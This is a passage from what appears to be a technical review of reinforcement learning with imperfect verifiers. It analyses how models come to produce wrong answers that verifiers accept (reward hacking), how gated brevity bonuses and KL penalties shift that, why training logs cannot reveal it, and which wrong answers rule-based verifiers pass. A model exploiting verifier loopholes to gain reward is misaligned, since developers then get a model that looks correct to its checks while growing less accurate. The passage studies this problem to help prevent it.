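A gated bonus moves the boundary between training that favours correct responses and training that favours wrong ones. None of these papers includes a bonus, so this is an inference from their formulas. With random errors, a correct response earns an average reward of (1 − FNR)(1 + αb_correct) and a wrong one earns FPR(1 + αb_wrong). Suppose a very lenient verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 70% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.2 and training without a bonus would favour correct responses. If α is 0.5, wrong responses are brief (b = 1) and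 correct ones are long (b = 0.2), correct responses earn 0.99 and wrong ones 1.05, so training favours wrong responses instead. This reversal requires a false positive rate above 66% in this example, so a brevity bonus is unlikely to reverse training when errors are random and uncommon.

Real verifiers also make systematic errors, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* acknowledges, and these need a separate analysis.

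### Errors attached to particular responses

In Rad and colleagues' model, a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts would behave like one more correct way of responding. Their equations also predict that training concentrates on whichever rewarded way of responding was most common at the start, which could be the wrong answer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case directly. Let c be the probability of a correct response and h the probability of an accepted wrong one. The acceptance rate is a = c + h, which is also the average reward, and the hacked share is H = h/a. They study gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Acceptance can then never fall, but correctness can. Since c = a(1 − H), its rate of change is

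dc/dt = (1 − H) da/dt − a dH/dt

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the hacked share rises from 30% to 45%, correct responses fall from 35% to 33% of all responses. If the hacked share had risen only to 40%, correct responses would have increased to 36%, so a policy can still be improving while its hacked share grows.

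Moya and colleagues then derive when the hacked share grows. For each kind of response, they take the direction in which a change of weights raises its probability fastest. Call these directions u_correct, u_wrong (for accepted wrong responses) and u_rejected. The odds of a wrong response among accepted ones, h/c, change at the rate

d log(h/c)/dt = a(1 − a) [ (u_wrong − u_correct)·(u_correct − u_rejected) + H‖u_wrong − u_correct‖² ]

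Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong responses over correct ones. This could happen if the verifier rejects responses that never reach a final answer, and learning to state a final answer helps guesses more than it helps real solutions. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it suppresses exploits.

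The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted wrong responses contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the larger that share, the harder training pushes toward them. This could create a feedback loop, but the directions change during training, which may interrupt it.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, with a separately adjustable weight for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2H, so the hacked share grows only if more than half of the accepted responses are already wrong. A policy with shared features can behave differently. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple one-step decision problem, correctness improved when the hacked share started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%. A small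 language model trained with GRPO also gained reward while losing correctness.

Adding a gated bonus to the three-answer case changes both the threshold and the final outcome. This again is an inference, because Moya and colleagues study only accept-or-reject rewards. If r_wrong and r_correct are the rewards of the exploit and the correct answer, and r_mean is the average reward, the log odds change at the rate

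h(r_wrong − r_mean) − c(r_correct − r_mean)

Suppose the policy starts with 40% correct answers, 20% exploits and 40% rejected answers. Without a bonus, the rate is −0.08, so exploits become less common relative to correct answers. With the brevity bonus used earlier, the reward is 1.1 for a correct answer and 1.5 for an exploit. The rate is then +0.008, so exploits become more common relative to correct answers, even though they start out half as common.

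The bonus makes a larger difference once the verifier accepts every answer. Without a bonus, learning stops at that point and the remaining correct answers survive. With the bonus, the exploit grows relative to correct answers at the rate 2hc(r_wrong − r_correct). This rate is always positive for a brief exploit, so correct answers keep losing probability until none are left. If the exploit earns a lower bonus than the correct answer, the rate is always negative and the exploit disappears.

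Moya and colleagues' results assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, that training follows the exact gradient, and that the verifier and the set of prompts stay fixed. If false negatives occur, the growth formula still describes accepted responses, but total correctness also includes the rejected correct ones and can change differently. Real training takes finite steps from sampled responses, often with an optimizer such as Adam that rescales each update, so the formula describes what raises or lowers the hacked share at one moment and does not forecast a whole run. It also describes an average over prompts, which can improve while some prompts get worse.

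### Why training records cannot expose accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect a growing hacked share from the training logs alone, even if the logs include every prompt, sampled response, verdict, gradient and set of weights. They assume that the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

The proof compares two possible worlds that have the same verifier, starting model and random draws. All accepted responses are correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The first prompt and sampled response are the same in both, so the verdict and the update are too. The updated policies are therefore identical, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records match completely. A monitor that uses only the record must give the same output in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the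 first or misses the errors in the second.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify which ones. For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which a monitor mislabels it at least half the time. A controller that uses only the record also cannot guarantee that it will make wrong responses rarer without making correct ones rarer too, because the correct and wrong responses may be swapped in another possible world with the same record.

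The argument should extend to a gated bonus, because a program computes the bonus from only the response and the verdict, not from whether the answer is right. For example, a log might show accepted responses becoming much shorter either because the policy has learned concise solutions or because it has learned a brief exploit. A developer can tell the two apart by solving some of the problems independently. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only monitors that use no outside information about the task. Moya and colleagues use outside checks of this kind, auditing some accepted responses to build a correction to training.

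### The optimum with a KL penalty

Gradient flow describes how training moves. Another approach asks where it would end if it could fully optimize its objective. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take the standard objective, which is average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If π_0(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

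π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

With accept-or-reject rewards, every accepted response has r = 1, so its weight is multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/τ), before normalization. The odds between any two accepted responses therefore do not change. Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses are correct, 2% are exploits that the verifier accepts, and 78% are rejected. The hacked share of accepted responses is then 1/11, or about 9%. At the optimum with τ = 0.1, the verifier accepts more than 99.9% of responses, and the hacked share is still about 9%.

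Training to this optimum removes rejected responses and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as τ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to accepted responses. The optimum need not be diverse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that targets defined by weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards tend to concentrate on few answers.

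The filter result applies to each prompt separately, and the hacked share pooled over prompts can rise even when the share on each prompt stays the same. Suppose the verifier initially accepts 80% of responses to an easy prompt and 20% of responses to a hard one, and that 5% of the accepted responses to the easy prompt and half of those to the hard prompt are wrong. The pooled hacked share is 14%. After training, the verifier accepts nearly everything on both prompts, so the two count equally and the pooled share rises to 27.5%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this shift alone would have added 0.057 to the pooled share, so they averaged the shares of individual prompts instead.

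### Wrong answers shared across prompts

Li and colleagues used the filter result as a baseline and tested whether ordinary training departs from it. They trained a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. Every response was one of the 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string per prompt, so its false positive rate was the same in every condition. Only the number of prompts that shared a wrong string varied. The starting model answered correctly 44% of the time and had a hacked share of 0.128. The main experiment used no KL penalty.

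When the verifier accepted a different wrong string for each prompt, the hacked share fell to 0.025. When it accepted the same wrong string for all 64 prompts, the share rose to 0.160 and accuracy dropped from 0.974 to 0.840. A filter would have left the share at 0.128 in both cases.

The cause is that all prompts use the same weights. An update that makes "17" more likely as the answer to one prompt also makes it more likely for others. If V is the policy's average pass rate, a prompt that accepts the wrong string pushes it up with strength 1 − V, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down with strength V. If a fraction u of prompts accept the string and all have equal influence, the net push is

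u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When the policy passes half the time, the verifier must accept a wrong string on more than half of the prompts for training to make that string more likely. When the policy passes 90% of the time, the share must exceed 90%. Training can therefore favour a wrong answer early on and suppress it later. In real models, some prompts have more influence than others, so Li and colleagues weight each prompt by how often the policy produces the wrong string there and how strongly updates on that prompt affect the others. They caution that this is one of several influences of about the same size.

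To confirm that shared weights were responsible, they gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The hacked share then barely depended on how many prompts accepted the same string. Even when all 64 did, the hacked share fell by 0.090, and accuracy was 0.959.

More widely accepted errors tended to end with a larger share at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether that share finished above or below its starting value depended on the learning rate. The 0.160 figure averages ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting value. At three times that learning rate, the universal string's share rose in all ten runs, by 0.600 on average. With sampled GRPO, the share fell by 0.103 on average when each prompt had its own wrong string and rose by 0.663 when all prompts shared one. At the two highest learning rates, even strings accepted on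 only one prompt spread.

The number of errors in a verifier is thus a poor guide to their effect. Li and colleagues also compared two patches that removed equally many accepted wrong prompt–answer pairs. The first removed a string that was accepted for every prompt, and the second removed strings that were each accepted for only one prompt. Accuracy was higher with the first patch, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at the larger one.

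A KL penalty of 0.3 brought training back to the filter result, but this did not always help. For strings accepted on one prompt, ordinary training had reduced the hacked share. The penalty prevented that reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

These experiments used injected errors and a very small model, and Li and colleagues present their account of larger models as a hypothesis. It still suggests why a content-free opener, which a judge may accept on any question, could spread more easily than a bug that passes only one problem's tests. A brevity bonus may add to the effect. Brevity also carries over between prompts, so rewarding short correct answers to easy questions could make short guesses more common on hard ones, though no one has tested this.

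### The optimum with a gated bonus

The filter result holds only when all accepted responses earn the same reward, and a gated bonus makes their rewards differ. The general formula still applies because Dymetman's proof covers any reward with an upper limit. The extension below is an inference from that formula, and no published study has measured the shares it predicts.

An accepted response now earns 1 + αb, so the optimum multiplies the starting odds of an exploit to a correct answer by

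exp(α(b_exploit − b_honest)/τ)

With α = 0.3, a bonus gap of 0.8 in the exploit's favour and τ = 0.1, this factor is exp(2.4), or about 11, so a hacked share of 1% rises to about 10%. If the gap is −0.8 because honest answers follow a required format and the exploit mostly doesn't, the factor is about 1/11 and the hacked share falls from 1% to 0.09%.

The result is very sensitive to τ. The table starts from a hacked share of 1% and keeps α at 0.3.

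| KL weight τ | Hacked share if the exploit's bonus score is 0.8 higher | Hacked share if it is 0.8 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 0.0025% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Without a bonus, the hacked share would be 1% in every row. With a bonus, exploits become the majority when α times the bonus gap exceeds τ·log((1 − H_0)/H_0), where H_0 is the starting hacked share. For a starting share of 1%, that happens when τ is below about 0.05. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak, because the verifier scores all accepted responses equally and almost nothing else opposes the preference that the bonus adds.

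An added bonus of the same weight has the same effect on the hacked share, because the gate affects only the rewards of rejected responses. The product reward has a much larger effect. If correct answers have b = 0.2 and exploits have b = 1, then at τ = 0.1 it multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by exp(8), or about 3,000, which raises a hacked share of 1% to 97%.

### Why actual training may depart from the optimum

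A fixed τ of 0.1 is high by current standards. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) used 0.001 and 0.005, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used no penalty. Moving a policy entirely onto a response to which the starting model gave 1% probability incurs a penalty of log(100), or 4.6, times τ. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, which is more than the 0.24 that the bonus adds in the example above. At τ = 0.001 it is less than 0.005, which does little to prevent the shift. *ARMOR* (2026) likewise reports that a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses with little penalty if its reference model already produces them.

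Some developers also replace the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did. If each phase reached its optimum, the factor would apply again after every replacement. With a factor of 11, three phases would raise the hacked share from 1% to about 10%, then 55%, then 93%.

GRPO also has a different optimum. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) studied the policies that GRPO's updates leave unchanged. They found that its penalty does not behave like the KL divergence in the standard objective, and that dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ changes the effective penalty weight from τ to τσ. Equally rewarded responses still keep their starting odds relative to each other if there is no bonus. When a bonus is added, the penalty restrains the policy less as the differences between rewards shrink.

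Their formulas give the resting point for a prompt where the verifier accepts every response. The table again assumes a starting hacked share of 1%, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, with only two kinds of response and very large groups.

| Objective | Exploit's bonus score 0.8 higher | Exploit's bonus score 0.8 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL objective | 10% | 0.09% |
| GRPO's penalty, without dividing by σ | 59% | 0.29% |
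| GRPO's penalty, dividing by σ | 99% | 0.0001% |

In the last row, α cancels, as it did for a single unanimous group, so even a tiny bonus would produce the same shares. The standard formula may therefore greatly understate how far a bonus can shift a GRPO policy in either direction.

Real models cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman argues that this limit keeps them from reaching the filtered distribution, and that lowering τ instead pushes them toward a few accepted outputs. In one of his examples, a policy that passes 98% of the time but mostly produces one answer scores better than a policy that passes 93% of the time and stays close to the original proportions. If a model can produce an exploit more reliably than a correct solution, this pressure could favour the exploit even without a bonus.

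Limited sampling also makes exploits less likely to spread. The optimum depends on every response to which the starting model gives a nonzero probability, but training reinforces only responses that the policy samples. An exploit with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 responses. An exploit with a probability of one in a million appears in about 16 of every million groups, so a run may end before the policy ever samples it.

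## Experiments on paying bonuses only for correct answers

Experiments with trained models support gating bonuses on correctness, mainly because policies tend to collect the bonus and lose accuracy when wrong answers also earn it. The same experiments show that a gate does not always prevent this loss. None of them measured how often the verifier accepted wrong answers during training, so they test gates mostly on the assumption that the verifier is right.

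### Early rewards for short correct answers

*Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) based its reward on comparing pairs of responses to the same problem. When one response was correct and the other wrong, the correct one gained 5 points and the wrong one lost 5. When both were correct, the shorter gained 1 point and the longer lost 1. When both were wrong, neither gained points, so wrong answers were not rewarded for being short.

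With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward cut the average response from 4,137 tokens in a baseline run to 2,879, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 49.4% to 49.8%. Responses shrank by 42% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, but by only 23% on harder problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. According to Lee and colleagues, work on Short-RL, another method from 2025, showed in practice that training can be more stable when length penalties apply only to correct answers. Hu and colleagues, who adjust the penalty for each problem, report responses up to 52.6% shorter with improved accuracy.

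Yang and colleagues also tried their idea on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. A language model judged which of two responses was better, and the better one earned extra reward if it was shorter. The trained models ended up writing almost no reasoning before answering. The judge still preferred the larger model's responses to the baseline's by about 10 percentage points. However, the same judge was used for both training and evaluation, so this result can't show whether the model had learned to write better short answers or to exploit the judge's mistakes.

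### Lowering the weight or adding a gate

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA made the most detailed comparison of added and gated bonuses, training models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level math problems. A response earned 1 point if its final answer matched the reference and another if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. With the two rewards added together, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Under GRPO, correctness later recovered, then began to fall again after about 400 steps.

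One possible remedy is to give length less weight. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, 85.6% of its responses to AIME problems exceeded 4,000 tokens. After training with GRPO and an added length reward, between 2.1% and 2.5% did at the original weight, 0.75 and 0.5, and only 4.9% did at 0.25. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell, but stayed below the starting model's 55.4%.

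GRPO's normalization may partly explain why lower weights made little difference to length, because it cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. But lower weights also made little difference under GDPO, which preserves the weight in those groups. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to brevity being by far the easier goal.

They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at the largest and smallest weights. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

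| Length reward | Weight | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Added, GRPO | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Added, GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| Gated, GRPO | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| Gated, GRPO | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
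| Added, GDPO | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Added, GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Gated, GDPO | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Gated, GDPO | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Under GRPO, paying the bonus only for correct answers (the gate) raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points at full weight but left the five-benchmark average unchanged. At a weight of 0.25, it raised the average by 1.8 points. Under GDPO, it raised the average by 1.6 to 2.2 points at every weight. The gate also gave designers more control, because each reduction in weight allowed more long responses. When the reward was added without the gate, its weight had little consistent effect until it reached 0.25.

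These gains came with longer responses. No run with an added reward produced as many long responses as the gated runs did, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of better incentives from that of longer reasoning. The tables also include no run trained on correctness alone, so they don't show how gating compares with no bonus.

Liu and colleagues treated a matching final answer as correct in both training and evaluation and did not measure the matching rule's errors. If a policy had learned to give wrong answers that the rule accepts, those answers could have raised its benchmark accuracy as well as its reward.

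Their programming experiments gave the length reward only to code that passed all the tests, so they don't compare gated and ungated length rewards. Some runs also included an ungated reward for code that ran without errors. Under GRPO, adding this reward reduced the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 14.1% to 3.9%, and test pass rates rose on three of four benchmarks. Under GDPO, pass rates fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. An ungated bonus may do less harm when it rewards something every correct answer needs, such as code that runs.

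### A search agent and a partial gate

In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a policy that gamed several added bonuses at once. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search tool. Its correctness score was F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The reward added a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported and subtracted penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. These applied whether or not the answer was right.

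Around step 500, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then multiplied the bonus and the penalties by F1·σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma concludes that a wrong answer now earns nothing for good behaviour, but this is true only if the answer shares no words with the reference. If the reference is "John Adams" and the model answers "John Quincy Adams", a different president, F1 is 0.8 and the factor is 0.55, so the wrong answer keeps about three-quarters of the bonus that a right answer would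 earn. The factor also removes the penalties when F1 is 0, so a completely wrong answer loses nothing for pointless searches.

Verma's later experiments make the case for the gate less clear. A run with an ungated bonus performed worse but did not collapse, while a run with no bonus, trained on F1 alone, collapsed by about step 600. Verma also warns that several sets of evaluation results for the agent disagree. Exact match served as a stricter check on F1 and revealed the original decline, but Verma did not measure how often F1 rewarded wrong answers.

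Verma notes that if almost every answer is wrong, as can happen on hard tasks, a gate that closes completely withholds almost every bonus and leaves the policy little to learn from. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* therefore reduces the bonus for wrong answers instead of removing it. Its policy writes small Python functions for the steps of a problem and can receive up to 1.80 for functions that run, pass their tests and fit together. The policy receives this bonus in full if the final answer is correct, and a quarter of it otherwise.

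The reward's other parts ensure that a correct answer in the required format earns at least 1.60 in total, while a wrong one earns at most 1.45. These limits hold only when the answer check is right. If the check accepted a wrong answer, that answer could earn up to 4.30. Training with this reward raised accuracy on 400 problems from 43.25% to 67.50%, but no run used a different gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

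The paper made a limited test of its program checks by confirming that reference programs passed and deliberately faulty ones failed. It did not measure the checks' error rate on the policy's own responses. After training, about 23% of the responses with correct final answers failed another requirement, such as a hidden test of one of the functions. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning. A gate that checks only the final answer would give such responses the full bonus.

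### Collapse with a bonus for correct answers only

Lee and colleagues tested whether a gate alone keeps training stable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. The runs differed only in their reward, but all included an ungated reward of 1 for using the required tags and putting the answer in a box.

The main series used a gated brevity bonus with α = 0.3 and added a length term for wrong answers, with a weight β of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Lee and colleagues defined a collapse as a period of at least 200 steps in which reasoning was very short and accuracy was at least 5% below its peak. The table gives MATH-500 results for this series and for three other rewards.

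| Reward | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.8% | 5,553 | – |
| Correctness only (step 1,000) | 88.8% | 4,091 | no |
| Gated bonus, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | no |
| Gated bonus, second run | 59.6% | 591 | from step 600 |
| Gated bonus, β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | from step 600 |
| Gated bonus, β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | from step 800 |
| Gated bonus, β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | from step 1,000 |
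| Length penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 | yes |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 | no |

The penalty on all answers was 0.3ℓ/L, where ℓ is the number of tokens and L the maximum. Apart from a constant, this is the added bonus V + αb with α = 0.3. The table therefore compares three basic designs on a small scale, with the same model and data. Training on correctness alone stayed stable, the added bonus led to collapse, and the gated bonus led to collapse in one of two runs.

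The gated run that survived also lost more accuracy than its MATH-500 score shows. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 30.0% for the starting model and 33.3% for the run without a bonus. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, it scored 33.2%, compared with 55.3% and 56.2%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. The main series of five runs is too small to establish this. All three runs with a positive β collapsed, but so did one of the two with β = 0. Even if β made no difference, there would be a 40% chance that the one surviving run had β = 0.

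The paper's wider comparison provides stronger evidence. All eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six others. (These add up to 14, although the paper lists 11 configurations.) However, the eight must include GRPO-LEAD, which gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, according to the paper's formula. GRPO-LEAD is therefore another method that rewards brevity only in correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 55.8%. Moving it to the other group changes the collapse counts to seven out of seven and two out of seven.

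The paper's formula and its analysis also give the length term opposite signs. In the formula, a wrong answer receives −β(1 − ℓ/L), so longer wrong answers are penalized less. With β = 0.1, the reward is −0.09 for a wrong answer that uses a tenth of the maximum length and −0.01 for one that uses nine-tenths. In the analysis, a wrong answer receives −βℓ, so shorter ones are penalized less. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to this pressure toward short wrong answers.

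The formula and the analysis cannot both describe the same runs. If the training code followed the formula, the extra term discouraged shorter responses, and the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the collapses. If the code followed the analysis, the term could have contributed to the collapses, as the paper suggests. The run with a length penalty on all answers avoids this ambiguity because its formula clearly favours short wrong answers over long ones.

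ACOER, Lee and colleagues' method, keeps the gate and adjusts the bonus during training. It measures length against a budget equal to 85% of the running average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02, rises in steps of 2% while accuracy holds, and falls in steps of 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 training steps. The reported run kept nearly all of the starting model's accuracy on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy on level 5 problems, the hardest, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

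Both adjustments depend on the verifier, whose errors Lee and colleagues did not measure. A short exploit would count as a correct answer, so it would lower the length budget. It would also keep measured accuracy high, so the bonus's weight would keep rising. ACOER may therefore prevent a collapse in which the verifier accepts fewer answers, but it cannot detect when accepted wrong answers replace correct ones.

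### Brevity that spread from easy tasks to hard ones

Vollmer, an independent researcher, reports two further problems from training Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model. In the first run, three-quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks solvable in 150 to 400 tokens. The rest were mathematics problems, with no science questions. The run encouraged short responses, in part by lowering the length limit from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens as long as few correct responses reached it.

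Over 198 steps, the model's score on a test of instruction following rose from 71.1% to 84.5%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 52.0% to 43.4%, and its median response on those questions shrank from 13,857 tokens to 2,687. Vollmer attributes this to the policy learning brevity on the easy tasks and applying it to science. That fits the suggestion, in the discussion of shared weights, that brevity carries over between prompts. However, the run does not show whether the policy was guessing on the science questions.

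Vollmer then trained a specialist model on mathematics and science problems, using the median-length reward analysed earlier. The table compares its checkpoints on GPQA Diamond and on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 13,857 | 39.4% |
| End of the first run | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
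| Specialist, step 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| Specialist, step 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| Specialist, step 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

The specialist recovered much of the lost accuracy by step 40 and then lost it again. Vollmer attributes the second decline to this reward giving long correct answers negative advantages once the verifier accepts more than two-thirds of a group. The timing fits, because the average acceptance rate had passed 56.7% by step 78 and some groups were above two-thirds. The early gains also make it unlikely that short reasoning alone caused the decline.

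This remains one researcher's observation. Vollmer trained other specialists with a correction for negative advantages but did not rerun this one with it, so there is no direct comparison. The HMMT score fell from 14 correct answers out of 33 at step 50 to 8 at step 78, and chance could account for part of that drop. Vollmer also did not measure false positives, and any would have brought groups to the two-thirds threshold sooner.

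### How much of the bonus leaks through a gate

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* includes a theorem that every incorrect answer earns less than every correct one, leaving aside a small format penalty. The theorem counts an answer as incorrect only if the verifier rejects it, so it does not cover wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The method's bonus rewards resemblance to an expert's solution, so it might favour honest answers over exploits, but the paper did not measure its effect on accepted wrong answers.

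If the verifier accepts a random fraction r of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns r(1 + αb) on average, which includes a bonus with weight αr. With α = 0.3 and r = 3.3%, that weight is about 0.01, the smallest weight on wrong answers that Lee and colleagues tested. They report that it was enough to cause collapse, which suggests that a gated brevity bonus could destabilize training even when the verifier accepts only about 3% of wrong answers. This prediction is untested, and it assumes that their analysis, not their printed formula, describes the runs.

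Error rates of this size are plausible. In Zhang's programming runs with ordinary tests, 8.82% of the rewarded responses failed a stricter set of tests, and an audit confirmed that close to half of these were wrong, so about 4.2% of rewarded responses were wrong. If the tests had accepted half of all responses and rejected no correct ones, they would have accepted 4.0% of wrong answers. At that rate, αr would be 0.012 for a bonus with α = 0.3, though Zhang's runs had no such bonus.

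However, the two rewards are distributed differently across wrong answers, which the average doesn't show. In Lee and colleagues' runs, every wrong answer received a small amount that depended on its length. In a group of 16 wrong answers in the same format, rewards differed only in these amounts, and GRPO's normalization scaled the differences up to the same size as differences in correctness. By contrast, a gate that accepts some wrong answers gives most wrong answers nothing and a few the whole bonus.

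With r = 3.3%, the verifier would reject all 16 wrong answers in 58% of such groups, and the policy would learn nothing from them. In another 32%, it would accept exactly one, whose advantage would be 3.87 regardless of its length. Length would affect the advantages only in the remaining 10%, where the verifier accepts two or more answers. Even there the effect would be limited. For example, two accepted answers with brevity scores of 0.2 and 1 would have advantages of 2.3 and 2.9. Random false acceptances should therefore cause much less of the sharp shortening that Lee and colleagues attribute to groups of wrong answers. They could still slightly but steadily favor short wrong answers in groups that also contain correct ones.

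Experiments with random verifier errors give some further reason for doubt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training models to write programs at different false positive and false negative rates. With a false negative rate of 5%, the best test score was 0.892 at a false positive rate of 5% and 0.906 at a rate of 15%. But these runs did not vary a brevity bonus, and a model's score can collapse after reaching its best value. Lee and colleagues' run with β = 0.01 reached 89.2% at step 200, slightly above the starting model, but fell to 65.4% by step 800.

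If the verifier's errors are systematic, the average leak may instead understate the danger. Each exploit of a loophole like the "python" one described earlier earns the bonus at its full weight of 0.3, and the average leak grows if the policy learns to use the loophole more often.

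## Which wrong answers verifiers accept, and how short and well formatted they are

Audits of verifiers mostly measure how often they err. Few measure the length and format of the wrong answers they accept, which the earlier calculations depend on, so parts of the comparison below rest on inference.

### Answer-matching rules

Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based verifiers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, which agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. The table gives precision (the fraction of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the fraction of correct answers that the verifier accepts). The hacked share is one minus precision.

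| Verifier | Precision, four mathematics datasets | Recall, four mathematics datasets | Precision and recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 1.00 and 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.00 and 0.58 |
| Hugging Face math-verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.98 and 0.47 |

Math-verify's hacked share was, more exactly, 1.2% on the dataset where its recall was lowest and 0.5% or less on the other three. These shares are low partly because the model was often right. Huang and colleagues also report the precision of random verdicts on the answers that math-verify rejected, which roughly equals the fraction of those answers that were correct. Together, these figures suggest that math-verify accepts between 0.5% and 2% of wrong mathematical answers, less than the 3.3% used in the earlier calculation of how much bonus wrong answers receive despite the gate.

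The low recall also lowers the reward for honest attempts, because the verifier rejects some correct answers. If a policy solves 60% of a set of science problems and the verifier's recall is 0.47, honest attempts pass only 28% of the time. In the brevity case analysed earlier, with α = 0.5, an exploit would then need to pass 21% of the time to earn more than an honest attempt, compared with 44% if the verifier recognised every correct answer.

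Audits have found few kinds of wrong answer that these rules accept. One is the near miss. For example, Xin's relative-tolerance rule accepts off-by-one answers when the reference answer is large. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, while three other verifiers rejected them all. Its error rate on another dataset would depend on how many of the reference answers are large.

A near miss passes only if the rule can extract the number, so it is usually in the expected format. A format bonus would reward it as much as it rewards a correct answer.

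Some rule-based verifiers accept answers in the wrong format. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated flawed responses and compared existing verifiers with stricter ones. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten gave the reference value somewhere in the text but broke Ray's format rule by not marking it as the final answer. A format bonus would favour properly marked answers over these.

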